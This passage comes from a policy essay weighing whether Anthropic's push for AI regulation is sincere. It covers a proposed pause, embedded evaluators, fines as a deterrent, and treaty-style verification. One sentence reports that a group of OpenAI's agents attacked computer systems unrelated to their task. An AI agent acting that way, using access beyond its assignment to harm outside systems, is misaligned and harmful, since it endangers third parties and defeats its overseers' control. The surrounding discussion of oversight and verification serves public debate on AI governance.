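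This defense does not make a developer look good, since a profit-seeking developer with the same record could use it too. Amodei doesn't rely on it entirely. He writes that Anthropic has "given up revenue or substantial chunks of our commercial lead" at many points for the sake of its mission. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when that hurts it in the near term and sometimes does not, and that at other times circumstances leave it no choice.

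In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026), who studies technology and politics, believes that Amodei is sincere but puts his commercial ambitions ahead of his concern. He writes that Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public." Someone who believes in staying at the frontier could answer that the share sale raised money to do so. That may be true, but the same answer could justify almost any profitable decision.

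### Amodei's call for rules that bind everyone

A developer that would be careful if its rivals were careful too should want a law that binds them all. Williams and Freund made this point in March 2026 and thought Anthropic was campaigning less vigorously than its own argument required. The company went much further in June, when it supported a pause in AI development if well-funded leading laboratories in several countries stopped on the same terms (Fortune, 2026). Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, told Scientific American that he did not consider the proposal a genuine call to slow down (*Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*).

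In September, Amodei argued that developers must improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. He had been persuaded by AI's growing role in building its successors and by an attack that a group of OpenAI's agents made on computer systems unrelated to their task. He proposed that independent evaluators work inside every leading company, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and that governments seek agreements with authoritarian states. Anthropic immediately committed to the evaluators but left the other two proposals to collective action.

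In his November essay, Amodei turned this plan into an outline for legislation: risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators inside companies, limits on AI that builds better AI, and slower frontier development. Karpf had complained in September that Amodei's proposals all benefited Anthropic, partly because they would require rivals to do what Anthropic already did. That is a fair objection to compulsory evaluators, but a required slowdown would also restrain Anthropic, which has one of the strongest models.

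The details Mowshowitz quotes from the November essay are harder to explain as self-interest. Amodei wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and he does not want compliance with a federal law to protect developers from lawsuits. A company trying to profit from regulation would probably ask for a single national rule and protection from lawsuits. But Anthropic gives up little by making these proposals unless Congress acts, and Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reported a chilly reception outside the company. Anthropic's continued support for a strict bill that had the votes to pass would be a better test of its motives.

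### What to do when motives stay hidden

Regulators can make a profit-seeking developer behave well without knowing its motive. A company that would gain $500 million by breaking a safety rule, and has a 50% chance of being caught, will obey if the penalty exceeds $1 billion. If inspectors raise the chance of detection to 90%, a penalty of about $556 million is enough. California's maximum fine of $1 million would be far too small on its own. The EU's maximum fine for developers of general-purpose models is 3% of annual revenue, which would be about $2 billion for Anthropic at its third-quarter revenue rate.

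Inspectors who depend on the company they inspect may not provide this deterrent. Amodei compares the evaluators inside Anthropic to the supervisors that regulators place in banks. Karpf replies that bank supervisors are effective because governments require them and can impose heavy fines. He also asks who will pay the evaluators, noting that Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. If evaluators earn far less than the staff they watch, many will eventually apply for jobs at Anthropic. He compares the arrangement to that of Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited the energy company Enron before Enron collapsed.

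Anthropic has tried to deal with part of this problem. Under its February policy, an outside reviewer of its risk reports may not have a financial interest in the company and should not depend on its approval. But Anthropic chooses the reviewer, and the policy requires a full review only if a report covers a highly capable model and leaves out important information. A law could let a public agency appoint the reviewers, pay them from a charge on all large developers, and act on their findings.

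A company's internal rules can also reduce the need to trust its executives. Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve a risk report if the case for proceeding depends largely on risks other developers are already creating. Staff can report violations anonymously. These rules make it harder for one person to abandon a safeguard quietly, but the board can change them. The Effective Altruism Forum essay *What could be more topical on the EAF* argues that Anthropic's governance is unlikely to hold under real pressure, and that employees should treat the company like any other leading AI developer.

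National laws cannot bind foreign competitors, so the same problem arises between governments. Scientific American reported that Anthropic cited arms-control agreements on intermediate-range nuclear missiles as a loose model for a pause, and said that laboratories would need a credible way to show they had slowed down. Under the 1987 treaty on those missiles, American and Soviet inspectors visited each other's bases and watched the weapons being destroyed, so neither government had to trust the other's intentions. Training runs, however, are much harder to count than missiles.
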